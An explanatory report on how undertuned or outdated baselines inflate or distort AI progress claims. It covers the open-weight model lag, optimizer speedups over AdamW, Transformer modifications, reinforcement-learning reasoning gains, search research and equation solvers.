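# Stale baselines and inflated progress claims in tracking frontier AI capabilities

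## What a baseline is and how it enters a progress claim

A baseline is the method, model or score that researchers compare a new result with, and every claim of progress in artificial intelligence depends on one. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published test scores that placed its V4 Pro model about two months behind the best American models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests that month and estimated that the model was about eight months behind.

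Each figure comes from finding the American models that V4 Pro resembled and counting back to their release, so the two can differ without an arithmetic mistake. On DeepSeek's scores, V4 Pro resembled GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were then about two months old, while on CAISI's tests it resembled the older GPT-5. CAISI derived the two-month figure from DeepSeek's data. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, gives a third published estimate, more modest than the two-month figure, that the model trailed the frontier "by approximately 3 to 6 months" on reasoning tasks.

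Errors in the reference point can make progress look larger or smaller than it is. Progress looks larger if a new method beats an old one that nobody set up properly. It looks smaller if a paper tests a two-year-old model and readers apply the result to today's AI.

### The terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers treat the scores as a sign of progress on some wider task. This is close to the definition in *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 survey papers on evaluation in machine learning. Its standard example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which a program's accuracy is used to measure how well it classifies images in general. A more recent example is SWE-bench Verified, which gives a model reports of real problems in popular Python software. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for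 AI agents* explains that a solution counts only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none that already passed.

The image-recognition network ResNet was claimed as an advance because it scored higher on ImageNet than an earlier network called VGG, which served as a baseline. A baseline can also be a person. Liao and colleagues cite a study in which five people labelled ImageNet pictures, with error rates from 2.7% to 8.1%. A program that erred on 4% of the pictures would have beaten three of the five and lost to the other two, so whether it was "better than humans" would depend on which person it was compared with.

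The frontier means the most capable models at a given date, and only the publicly available ones unless the text says otherwise. The date matters because a new release can make a comparison out of date. DeepSeek compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4, among other models. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that OpenAI released GPT-5.4 to developers on 5 March. Its successor, GPT-5.5, followed seven weeks later, on 24 April, which made the comparison out of date. That same day, The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* covered the V4 launch and still described GPT-5.4 as part of the current frontier.

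The developer of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run it. This is less than open source usually requires. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the standard open-source definition requires. A closed model, such as GPT-5.5, runs only on the servers of its developer or a partner, so outsiders can use it but cannot keep a copy.

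Researchers usually reach closed models, and often open ones, through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a hosted model and receive its output. The baseline then depends on a service that someone else runs. DeepSeek left GPT-5.4 out of its tests on very long documents because OpenAI's API failed on a large portion of the requests. The name in a request also does not always identify the model behind it. In the experiments for *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026), the names deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner both pointed to the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. OpenAI changed the model behind its name chat-latest on 24 June 2026 and again on 6 August.

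A snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version of a model with its own identifier, avoids the second problem. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 always refers to one snapshot, while the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent snapshot of that version. If a paper gives only the short name, readers have to guess which snapshot it tested.

The harness is the software around a model in a test. It includes the prompts, tools, retries and limit on tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). For its coding tests, DeepSeek gave V4 Pro a tool for running commands, a tool for editing files and a maximum of 500 steps. Anthropic points out that when a model works as an agent, taking many actions in a row, the score measures the model and harness together. Two scores for the same model on the same benchmark may therefore come from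 quite different systems.

A held-out test is one whose questions the evaluator keeps from the public and, as far as possible, from developers. For example, CAISI has not published the tasks in its PortBench, where a model must rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. CAISI also used a less secret test, the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, which measures abstract reasoning. "Semi-private" means that a limited number of outside parties may have seen the questions.

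### Three kinds of comparison

The oldest use of a baseline is to compare a new method with an old one. Liao and colleagues describe the reasoning in steps. Researchers have an idea, train a model that uses it, measure the model on a test set, find that it scores above existing methods, and conclude that the idea is an advance that should carry over to practical problems. The baseline enters when they judge the score to be an improvement. A score of 85% is not evidence of progress unless we know what the previous method would have scored under the same conditions. Those conditions include the effort put into tuning, because most methods have settings that researchers must adjust to get good results. If researchers spend a month tuning their own method and an afternoon tuning the old one, part of the difference in scores comes from the difference in effort, and the old method is an undertuned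 baseline. Liao and colleagues found that this fault recurs across many areas of machine learning, and it usually makes the new method look better than it is.

Readers also make a comparison, mostly implicitly, between AI as a paper describes it and AI as it stands. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) defines the publication elicitation gap as the difference between the systems whose performance a paper reports and the systems a reasonable reader today would take it to be about. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinical study of GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, tested without tools, web search or step-by-step reasoning. The abstract states that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". The measurement may be sound, but the headline omits that a more capable publicly available model had already overtaken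 GPT-4o mini when the researchers ran the test. This error tends to understate what AI can do. But Gringras and Salahshoor caution that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth", since a newer model might fail the same test.

The remaining comparison is between open-weight and closed models. The capability gap is the difference in score between the best closed model and the best open-weight model, and the lag is how long ago closed models reached the level that open-weight models have now. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched the open one. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index that combines many tests, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*,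 reports roughly twice that lag for cybersecurity skills. Both figures concern public models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the lag behind those private models could well be longer.

This lag has practical uses that the other two comparisons lack. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, so any dangerous ability in the model stays available for misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the lag in cyber capabilities as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare before similar capabilities may become available without the same safeguards. If an evaluator reports a lag of eight months when it is really four, defenders would think they have twice as much time as they do.

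### How an error reaches the lag

Every score contains some error. Let C and O be the true capabilities of the best closed and the best open-weight model, and let e(C) and e(O) be the errors in their measured scores, positive when a score is too high. Subtracting one measured score from the other gives

measured gap = (C − O) + (e(C) − e(O)).

The measured gap is the true gap plus the error in the closed score minus the error in the open score. To turn it into time, one divides by the speed at which the frontier is moving:

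lag ≈ gap ÷ rate of improvement at the frontier.

Suppose the true gap is 12 points and closed models improve by 2 points a month, so the true lag is 6 months. Now suppose the open model's training data included some of the test questions, which adds 4 points to its score and nothing to the closed model's. The measured gap falls to 8 points and the measured lag to 4 months, though the true gap is still 12 points. The table shows other combinations with the same invented gap and rate.

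| Error in closed score | Error in open score | Measured gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 12 points | 6 months |
| none | +4 | 8 points | 4 months |
| +4 | +4 | 12 points | 6 months |
| +4 | none | 16 points | 8 months |
| none | −4 | 16 points | 8 months |

The invented rate is close to a real one. Mozilla cites an average gap of 8 points, or about four months, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. That is 2 points a month, so an unequal error of one point would shift the lag by about two weeks.

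The division gives only an approximate lag, because the frontier does not move at a steady pace. In Raschka's figures, the leading closed model scored 368 in December 2026, 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro, which implies a rate of about 10 points a month over the preceding three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 45 points behind. Dividing 45 by 10 gives a lag of four and a half months, but the actual look-back was 177 days, or nearly six months, because closed models had been improving more slowly before those three months.

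The third row of the table is the reassuring one. An error that raises or lowers both scores by the same amount cancels. If a benchmark's answer key has a few mistakes in it, strong models all lose roughly the same number of points and the gap hardly moves. (There is a catch when the shared error grows over time. If, in the invented case, leaked questions add an extra point a month to everyone's scores, the gap stays at 12, but the frontier appears to gain 3 points a month and the lag shrinks to 4 months.)

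Errors in two models' scores cancel out of the gap between them only if they are equal, and they are often unequal. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes tests in which changing the scaffold, the part of the harness that lets a model act as an agent, changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for the closed GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking. If the same badly suited scaffold lowered each model's score by that many points, the gap would be wrong by 4 points rather than 15. Hosting errors are probably more unequal. Many companies serve the same open-weight model, and Epoch AI found some that cut responses short, returned nothing or rejected requests. Marking these failures as wrong answers lowers the open model's score but may not affect the score of the closed model, which runs on its own developer's servers.

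The same subtraction applies to a new method and its baseline, with the new method's score as C and the baseline's as O. Undertuning the baseline makes e(O) negative, so the gain looks too large. A reader who takes an old paper as a description of current AI is in a worse position, because only one side of the comparison has a measured score and there is no second error to offset the first.

The size of an error therefore matters less than whether it affects open-weight or closed models more. Leaked test questions shorten the measured lag if open-weight models benefit more from them and lengthen it if closed models do. Faulty hosting mainly affects open-weight models, so it makes them look further behind than they are.

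## Gains that shrink when the baseline is tuned

Researchers tune settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how far a model's weights move at each step of training. They try several values and keep the one that works best. This search can matter more than the choice of method, so a new method can appear to bring a large gain only because the baseline was undertuned.

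### How a search creates a gain

Suppose two methods are identical, and each trial of either scores 80% on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Researchers who try the old method once should expect 80%. If they try the new one 50 times and publish the best result, they should expect about 82.2%.

A single trial has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard deviations above the average. The chance that at least one of n independent trials does so is 1 − 0.977ⁿ, which is about a fifth for 10 trials and more than two thirds for 50. The table gives the expected best score when scores follow a bell curve.

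| Number of trials | Expected best, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 25 | 1.97 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The best score rises more slowly as trials are added, so most of the baseline's disadvantage comes from giving it only one or two. If the new method gets 50 trials, a baseline with 10 would trail by about 0.7 standard deviations, compared with 2.2 for a baseline with one.

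How to interpret the invented gain depends on why the trials differ. If they differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes chance events such as the order of the training data, the best score is due to luck, and a fresh run would probably fall back towards 80%. If they differ in the learning rate, the best trial may be better and stay better, but the old method could have had the same improvement. Researchers can guard against luck by picking the best trial on one set of questions and reporting its score on another, but this doesn't correct for running the old method with a bad learning rate.

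Researchers who study training often report a speedup instead of a score. They fix a target loss, where loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and count the training tokens each method needs to reach it:

speedup = tokens the baseline needs ÷ tokens the new method needs.

Suppose a new method needs 100 billion tokens to reach a given loss and a well-tuned baseline needs 110 billion, a speedup of 1.1. If a poor learning rate makes the baseline learn at half speed, it needs 220 billion tokens and the reported speedup becomes 2.2, because the baseline's slowdown multiplies the true speedup. A slowdown this large can correspond to a small difference in loss. If the loss were 2.5 + 0.5 × D^−0.3, with D the amount of data in some convenient unit, going from D = 1 to D = 2 would lower it only from 3.00 to 2.91, so a baseline whose final loss was 3% too high would look half as fast as it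 should.

*AutoTuneBench* (Chen, 2026) reports an extreme case from tuning a GPU kernel, a small program that runs one operation on a graphics chip. The best kernel was 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft, but only 2.03 times as fast as the version the search started from.

### Speedups over AdamW

An optimizer is the rule that turns each batch of training data into a change in the model's weights. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, and many papers have claimed that other optimizers train them 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025; revised October 2026) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers after tuning all of them.

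Wen and colleagues found that much of the speedup claimed for new optimizers came from comparing them with a poorly tuned AdamW baseline. Several earlier papers had trained AdamW with the recipe published for GPT-3 in 2020, which has a peak learning rate of 0.0006. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe for a 100-million-parameter model, AdamW became up to twice as fast, a gain as large as those claimed for most of the new optimizers.

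For the main comparison, they started each optimizer from settings close to those its inventors had used. They varied one setting at a time over a fixed grid, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change met that threshold. For AdamW, this covered eight settings, including batch size and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. They ran the full search for six combinations of model size and amount of data. For six more, they re-tuned only the settings whose best values had shifted. They then fitted formulas to the results from all twelve to predict good settings for a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

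Against the tuned AdamW, the highest speedup was 1.4 times, for models of about 0.1 billion parameters, and it fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Even that speedup did not give the largest models better test scores. After 193 billion tokens, AdamW averaged 67.15% on ten tests of language and common sense, and Muon, one of the fastest rivals, averaged 66.98%. Soap's inventors, whose optimizer was another fast rival, had been among the few to search separately for AdamW's best settings. Their claimed speedup of 1.4 times was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

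Giving AdamW and its rival Lion the same settings would not have been fair, because Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1. Comparing optimizers before training ends can also mislead, because their loss curves may cross as the learning rate falls towards the end.

Sophia's claimed twofold speedup is harder to blame on lack of effort, because its inventors did tune AdamW's learning rate. But their software did not fully shuffle the training data, and AdamW needs a much lower learning rate when data is poorly shuffled, so they had found the best rate for a faulty setup. With proper shuffling, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia for models under half a billion parameters.

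All these figures are in tokens. Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, points out that an optimizer can do well per token and badly per hour, or the reverse. AdamW adjusts each weight separately, while Muon and Soap multiply whole matrices, which takes longer. Wen and colleagues cite work that brought the extra time below 10% per step. That overhead is small compared with a 2x speedup, but it could cancel most of a 1.1x speedup.

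Carefully tuned benchmarks can still disagree. Wen and colleagues found the optimizer Muon clearly ahead of Mars, but in a similar benchmark that Semenov and colleagues (2025) ran at about the same time, Mars and another optimizer, AdEMAMix, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between updates. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, while Wen's team never used batches below 400,000. Small batches make updates noisy, and Mars and AdEMAMix average out noise well. The batch sizes were closer in larger runs, but there Semenov and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, carried over from smaller models, while Wen's team found that 0.004 to 0.008 worked better.

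This is one side's account, and it rests on what Wen's team call an initial investigation. If it is right, a baseline can only be "well tuned" for particular hardware. Small batches suit a laboratory with a few GPUs, while large ones suit one that has to keep 128 chips busy, so each team may have found the right ranking for its own machines.

A more serious limit is that frontier developers train models far larger than 1.2 billion parameters, and a trend measured on small models may not continue. Wen and colleagues extrapolated their trend and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens per parameter. In June 2026, a team that included some of the same researchers published a sequel that casts doubt on this forecast.

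*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) replaced weight decay with Hyperball, a rule that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon again gained only about 10% on AdamW. Muon with Hyperball gained 20–30%, and its advantage grew with the length of training. The team also trained 8-billion-parameter models on 159 billion tokens, close to the conditions of the earlier forecast. There, Muon with Hyperball ended with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's.

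So the shrinking advantage may have come from the way researchers combined Muon with weight decay, and a better combination may preserve more of that advantage. But the evidence from the largest models is weak, because the team chose the settings for both 8-billion-parameter runs by hand. On a public benchmark that counts training steps, Hyperball added almost nothing to a tuned Muon. Training took 3,325 steps with or without Hyperball, and the losses differed by less than 0.001.

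### One recipe for every method

Some researchers avoid unequal tuning by tuning nothing. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 40 proposed changes to the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. The team trained models of about 223 million parameters with almost the same settings throughout, and most of the changes did not help. Those that did were mainly small alterations, changes that added parameters or computing time, or ideas first developed in the software the team used for its tests. SwiGLU, a small alteration that replaces a function inside each layer, raised the average score on a set of language-understanding tasks from 71.66 to 76.00.

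A shared recipe can be unfair to the new method, since people have usually developed the recipe while working with the old one. Narang and colleagues considered this and tried tuning the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly and had a loss of 2.40, compared with 2.182 for the ordinary Transformer. Only two of the 25 configurations they tried beat the starting point, and the best reached 2.265. The ordinary Transformer still had a lower loss without any such search, which is good evidence against the Universal Transformer at this size. The result doesn't show how much tuning would have helped the other modifications that did worse than the baseline. The team argued that a useful change should work without special settings, but by that standard an optimizer like Lion would fail merely because it needs a different weight decay.

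A faulty re-implementation can also handicap a new method. Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques they had re-implemented, and the six who replied all confirmed that the code was correct.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, testing 19 mostly newer changes on models with 1.2 billion parameters. By then SwiGLU was part of the baseline. They trained the baseline with three different seeds to measure how much scores vary by chance, and found a standard deviation of 0.21 points on the average of 12 tests. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 62% chance that at least one useless change will look significant, so they also applied a stricter threshold. Six changes looked better than the baseline at the usual threshold, and two at the stricter one. One of the two, HybridNorm,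 then failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three seeds.

The main conclusion, that most changes do not transfer, seems too strong given these results. Zhao and colleagues also trained seven other promising changes at 3 billion parameters. All seven beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, and six of them had missed the stricter threshold at the smaller size. They ran the baseline only once at 3 billion parameters, so an unusually low score on that run would make all seven changes look better than they are. But if scores vary by chance about as much at that size as at 1.2 billion, bad luck alone would not easily explain a gap of 0.9 points.

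Zhao and colleagues' re-implementation of HyperConnections left out part of the method. HyperConnections adds extra routes between layers and mixes signals on the way into a layer as well as on the way out, but the software they used for every method allowed only the mixing on the way out. Their version lost 2 points at 1.2 billion parameters and failed to train at 3 billion, but these results are weak evidence about the original.

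They also found that a change called Sigmoid Attention ended with a loss only 2.4% above the baseline's but scored 16 points lower on the 12 tests. Wen's team used loss as their main measure and found that it tracked test scores well, so the mismatch may be specific to certain changes in network design. Still, the Sigmoid Attention result is a reason for optimizer studies to report both loss and test scores.

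### Reasoning models that started too low

When the baseline is an existing language model, researchers can undertune it just by testing it badly. In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers claiming that reinforcement learning improved models' reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In most of the papers, the model's score before this training was well below the score its developer or independent testers had reported. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the original model did when tested properly.

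The likely causes of a low baseline score are mundane: a prompt in the wrong format, an unsuitable randomness setting, a low limit on answer length, or a grading program that cannot find the answer in the text. A correct answer that the grader misses scores zero. Reinforcement learning can teach the model to write answers in a format the grader recognizes, which will raise the score even if the model has not improved at mathematics.

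*Spurious Rewards* reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, started at about 49% on a set of 500 problems and gained 21.4 points when trained with random rewards and 28.8 points when rewarded for correct answers. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured the same untrained model at 64.3%. Measured from that baseline, the same final scores would be gains of about 6 points for random rewards and about 14 for correct ones.

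That subtraction is only suggestive, because it mixes two test set-ups, and a better set-up might have raised the trained model's score too. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not re-test the trained models. They asked that future papers release the trained weights and individual answers so that others can make the comparison properly. They established that the papers had not shown how much reinforcement learning added, though it may still have helped.

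Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested released models in one set-up, with settings tuned for each model. They first measured how much the same model's score can vary. AIME'24, a popular test in this field, has only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. Across 20 seeds, the standard deviation of a model's score on their small tests ranged from 5 to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters moved them by up to 8 points, and changing only the testing software changed one model's score from 22.2% to 17.7%.

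Over repeated runs on AIME'24, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Someone who ran it ten times and published only the best score would, on average, report a gain of more than 7 points over that average without changing the model.

The table shows this model and four others that developers trained from it with reinforcement learning. Scores on the two AIME tests are averages over ten seeds, and MATH500 scores are averages over three.

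| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (baseline) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10–15% on several tests, but these disappeared in the re-test. DeepScaleR's gain remained, and it also improved on the newer AIME'25. Hochlehnert and colleagues count STILL-3 among the models with no significant improvement, which is debatable because its 6-point lead on AIME'24 is about 2.6 times the standard error of the difference between two ten-seed averages. With so many models and tests, one such result could easily be chance, but it is still weak evidence for a gain.

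Reinforcement learning did better when it started from models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Three versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained this way scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH500, compared with 64.3% for the original model, a real gain of 12 to 15 points in a single set-up. However, the developer's own instruction-following version scored 82.9%, so the new methods look good only when the original model is the baseline. Training on worked solutions from stronger models, a simpler technique, gave gains that held up across most of the tests.

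### Cheap baselines for graphs and for science

Sometimes researchers leave out the strongest simple baseline. Podstawski (2026), in *Big Claims, Small Margins*, looked for such cases in work that uses language models to classify the nodes of a graph when the nodes carry text, such as research papers linked by citations. Podstawski took 24 tasks from three recent studies, gave each of four methods that need little compute 50 tuning trials on the studies' own data, and compared the results with each study's best reported score for a method based on a language model.

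The strongest lightweight method, Correct & Smooth, classifies each text by its words and then adjusts the result using the labels of neighbouring nodes. It trailed the language-model method by a median of 2.3 points, and on 15 of the 24 tasks it came within 3 points or did better. But several of the language models' gains clearly remained, including a lead of more than 10 points on Reddit posts. Of the 22 tasks where a statistical test was possible, the language-model method was significantly better on 12 and significantly worse on one.

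The other nine are not necessarily ties. On one version of a citation dataset called Cora, Correct & Smooth trailed by 1.7 points and the difference was not significant. On a dataset of computer products it trailed by 1.5 points, but the difference was significant because scores on that dataset hardly varied between runs. As Podstawski writes, "a non-significant difference is not evidence of equivalence", and with only four runs on many of these tasks, even a useful gain could fail to reach significance.

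The comparison could be off in either direction. Podstawski did not re-run the language-model methods, which may have had less or more tuning than 50 trials. The reference score for each task is also the best of several methods on the test data, so it again benefits from choosing a maximum.

Podstawski also read researchers' released code and found baselines with much worse problems than poor tuning. One program paired the texts of Cora with labels in a different order, so only 18.4% matched. A simple word-based classifier reached 29.1% with that pairing and 80.9% after Podstawski corrected it. It is unclear whether the published results came from this program, but anyone who used it would conclude that the texts were nearly worthless. Two papers also reported different scores for the same method, GraphGPT, on the same division of the data: 94.23% and 81.76%, probably because they used different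 configurations. An improvement measured against GraphGPT could therefore change by about 12 points depending on which paper's score was copied.

Other researchers have tried to automate the search for a missing baseline. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, collected 36 prediction tasks from studies in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, each of which had proposed a new deep-learning method. They asked the language model Claude Opus 5 to write a reasonable baseline for each task. Its program had to run within 30 minutes on ordinary processors and could not use a pretrained model. They measured the result as

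strength = (automatic baseline − trivial predictor) ÷ (published method − trivial predictor),

where a trivial predictor might always give the most common answer. If the trivial score is 50%, the published score 90% and the automatic baseline's 88%, the strength is 38 ÷ 40, or 95%.

The median strength was 95.5%, and on 12 of the 36 tasks the automatic baseline matched or beat the published method. Half an hour of computing would have cast doubt on a third of these claims of better prediction. The median is harder to interpret, because the last few per cent above a trivial predictor may be both hard to gain and what matters in practice.

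Some of the baselines were also less simple than the name suggests, since 47 of the 157 programs that produced a score used PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks. A further 23 attempts produced no score, and counting them as zero lowers the mean strength from 85.7% to 79.6%. For most tasks, Claude could also read the published score it had to match, but this probably did not explain much of the result. When those scores were hidden on nine tasks, four of them among the 36, single attempts still reached a mean strength of 88%, though Claude was set to reason for longer.

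### The cost of equal searches

The natural remedy is to give the baseline the same search budget as the new method, as Podstawski recommends. Equal budgets roughly cancel the advantage each method is expected to gain from choosing its best trial. But they do not make the searches equally good, because a method with eight important settings needs more trials than a method with two, and a popular baseline starts from years of other people's tuning. Instead of fixing the number of trials, Wen's team searched until further changes stopped helping, which is fairer but makes the length of the search hard to predict.

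Tuning takes little compute for small prediction tasks, but the amount soon becomes very large for language models. One run at 1.2 billion parameters took Zhao and colleagues about 16 hours on eight accelerators, the specialised chips used for training, or 128 accelerator-hours. Running all 20 configurations once takes about 2,600 accelerator-hours. Fifty trials of each would take 128,000, or nearly 15 years on one chip. Zhao and colleagues lacked the resources for even the eight extra runs that would have given three seeds to each of their four other promising changes.

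Hyperball may reduce how much researchers have to re-tune as models grow. In tests across models of different widths and depths, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, compared with 2 to 4 without it. Otherwise, researchers have to tune small models and extrapolate, as Wen and colleagues did. At 1.2 billion parameters, their predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best found by a full search, but they could check this for only one optimizer, AdamW.

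## How often papers use weak or outdated comparisons

Re-tuning experiments show that a weak baseline can create a gain, but each covers only a few methods. Finding out how common weak baselines are requires reading many papers and applying one definition of "weak" to all of them. Researchers have done this for several fields, with results from 29% to 79%, but their definitions differ too much to compare the figures.

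### Two decades of search research

Information retrieval, the study of search engines, has the longest record. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) supplies shared sets of documents and queries and publishes participating teams' scores, so anyone can compare a later paper's baseline with the best scores from when the test was new.

*Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) tabulated scores from papers published at two of the field's main conferences between 1998 and 2008. The survey covered 108 papers, according to *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a short paper on it by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues. All 108 reported results for ranking documents on TREC collections, usually as mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as relevant documents move up the list.

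Scores showed no upward trend over the decade, although they would have risen if each claimed gain had built on earlier ones. Baselines often scored below the median system from the original TREC event. Terrier, a free search program released in 2005, scored 0.248 on one collection, higher than all but four of the results researchers published on that collection after Terrier's release. Scores on one web search task did keep improving.

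Many later papers cited the survey as proof that search had stopped improving. *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) showed that this claim went too far, although weak baselines were still common. The survey's best-known charts compared results for short queries with record scores that systems had mostly reached using long descriptions of what the user wanted. When Kharazmi and colleagues redrew one chart using only short queries, published results had beaten the TREC record more than once on every collection in it, and most published results beat the record on two of them.

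Lin (2018), in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, raised the complaint again about neural rankers. Lin tuned an older system that scores documents by the query's words, adds words from the top results to the query (a step called RM3) and searches again. The tuned system scored 0.2973, against 0.2971 for the best model in one recent neural paper, and 0.299 against 0.272 for another. Lin chose the two papers as examples and wrote that they did not support any claim about the literature as a whole.

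In 2019, Lin and three co-authors searched 11 journals and conferences from 2005 to 2018 for papers with results on Robust04, a TREC collection from 2004 (Yang, Lu and colleagues, *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*). They found 109 papers with usable scores. In 36 of these (33%), the baseline was below 0.258, the median score at the 2004 event. Baselines were this low in 8 of 18 neural papers and 28 of the other 91, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

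That median is a low bar for a paper published up to 14 years later. In 65 of the papers (60%), even the best new result scored below RM3 with its default settings. Some of those papers had other aims, such as faster search, so a low score was not always a failure.

A method first tested against a weak baseline may still be useful. Yang and colleagues added five neural models to a tuned RM3 system that scored 0.3033. One of them, DRMM, raised the score to 0.3152, and the other four made no significant difference. In a larger test of the same kind, gains over weak baselines were a poor guide to results with strong ones. Kharazmi and colleagues applied techniques that make search results more varied to 71 existing systems. One technique significantly improved 18 of the 19 weak systems but only one of the 10 strong ones, and another significantly harmed eight of the 10 strong systems.

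### Two rules for comparing equation solvers

A partial differential equation describes how a quantity, such as the speed of a fluid, changes across space and time. Standard solvers usually divide space into a grid and advance in small time steps. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce similar answers faster.

For *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), McGreivy and Hakim tried to find every paper up to April 2023 that compared the speed of machine learning with that of a standard solver on a fluid-related equation. They started from researchers they knew, followed citations and examined 358 articles, of which 82 qualified. In 76 of these, the authors claimed to beat the standard solver, in four they reported doing worse, and in two the results were similar or mixed.

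They judged the main claim in each of the 76 papers by two rules. The first is to compare at equal accuracy or equal running time. Researchers often break it by timing a network against the highly accurate solver that produced its training data. That solver would also run faster at lower accuracy. In two dimensions, moving from a 64 × 64 grid to an 8 × 8 grid cuts the number of cells by a factor of 64, and the solver can often take time steps eight times as long. Together these changes cut the work by a factor of 512, which a comparison that ignored accuracy would count as a speedup even though the solver is the same.

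The second rule is to compare with an efficient method for the equation being solved, because standard methods can differ in speed by orders of magnitude.

Of the 76 papers, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful and 14 passed. In 35 of the 60, the only clear fault was comparing methods at unequal accuracy, though seven of these probably also used an inefficient standard solver. The other 25 clearly broke the second rule, which takes more expertise to judge. McGreivy and Hakim passed a paper when they could not tell, so they may have missed some weak baselines.

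An unfair comparison leaves the true speedup unknown, and the network may still be faster. McGreivy and Hakim therefore repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. The table shows six of them.

| Equation | Claimed speed of the new method | Speed against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Incompressible flow, 2D | up to 1,000× faster | 7× faster |
| Incompressible flow, 2D | 40–80× faster | slightly slower |
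| Advection, 1D | 24× faster | 10× slower |
| Burgers', 1D | up to 1,000× faster | 10× slower |
| Burgers', 1D | 22–75× faster | 4–10× slower |
| Poisson, 2D | up to 12× faster | 35–500× slower |

The standard solver did better in seven of the ten cases. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on simple problems, so this does not mean that 70% of the claims in the field would reverse. They also noticed that papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains, so a very large speedup is a reason to check the baseline.

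McGreivy and Hakim also looked for reporting bias, the tendency of researchers to publish or emphasise good results more than bad ones. Of the 232 abstracts in a random sample from the field that mentioned an experimental result, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative ones. The methods might just work well, so McGreivy and Hakim looked for papers where researchers had reason to expect a bad result. They sampled 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which are known to be slower than standard solvers on this kind of problem. Only five (8%) gave the speed comparison in the abstract, whereas 61 of the 76 papers claiming to outperform standard solvers did so (80%).

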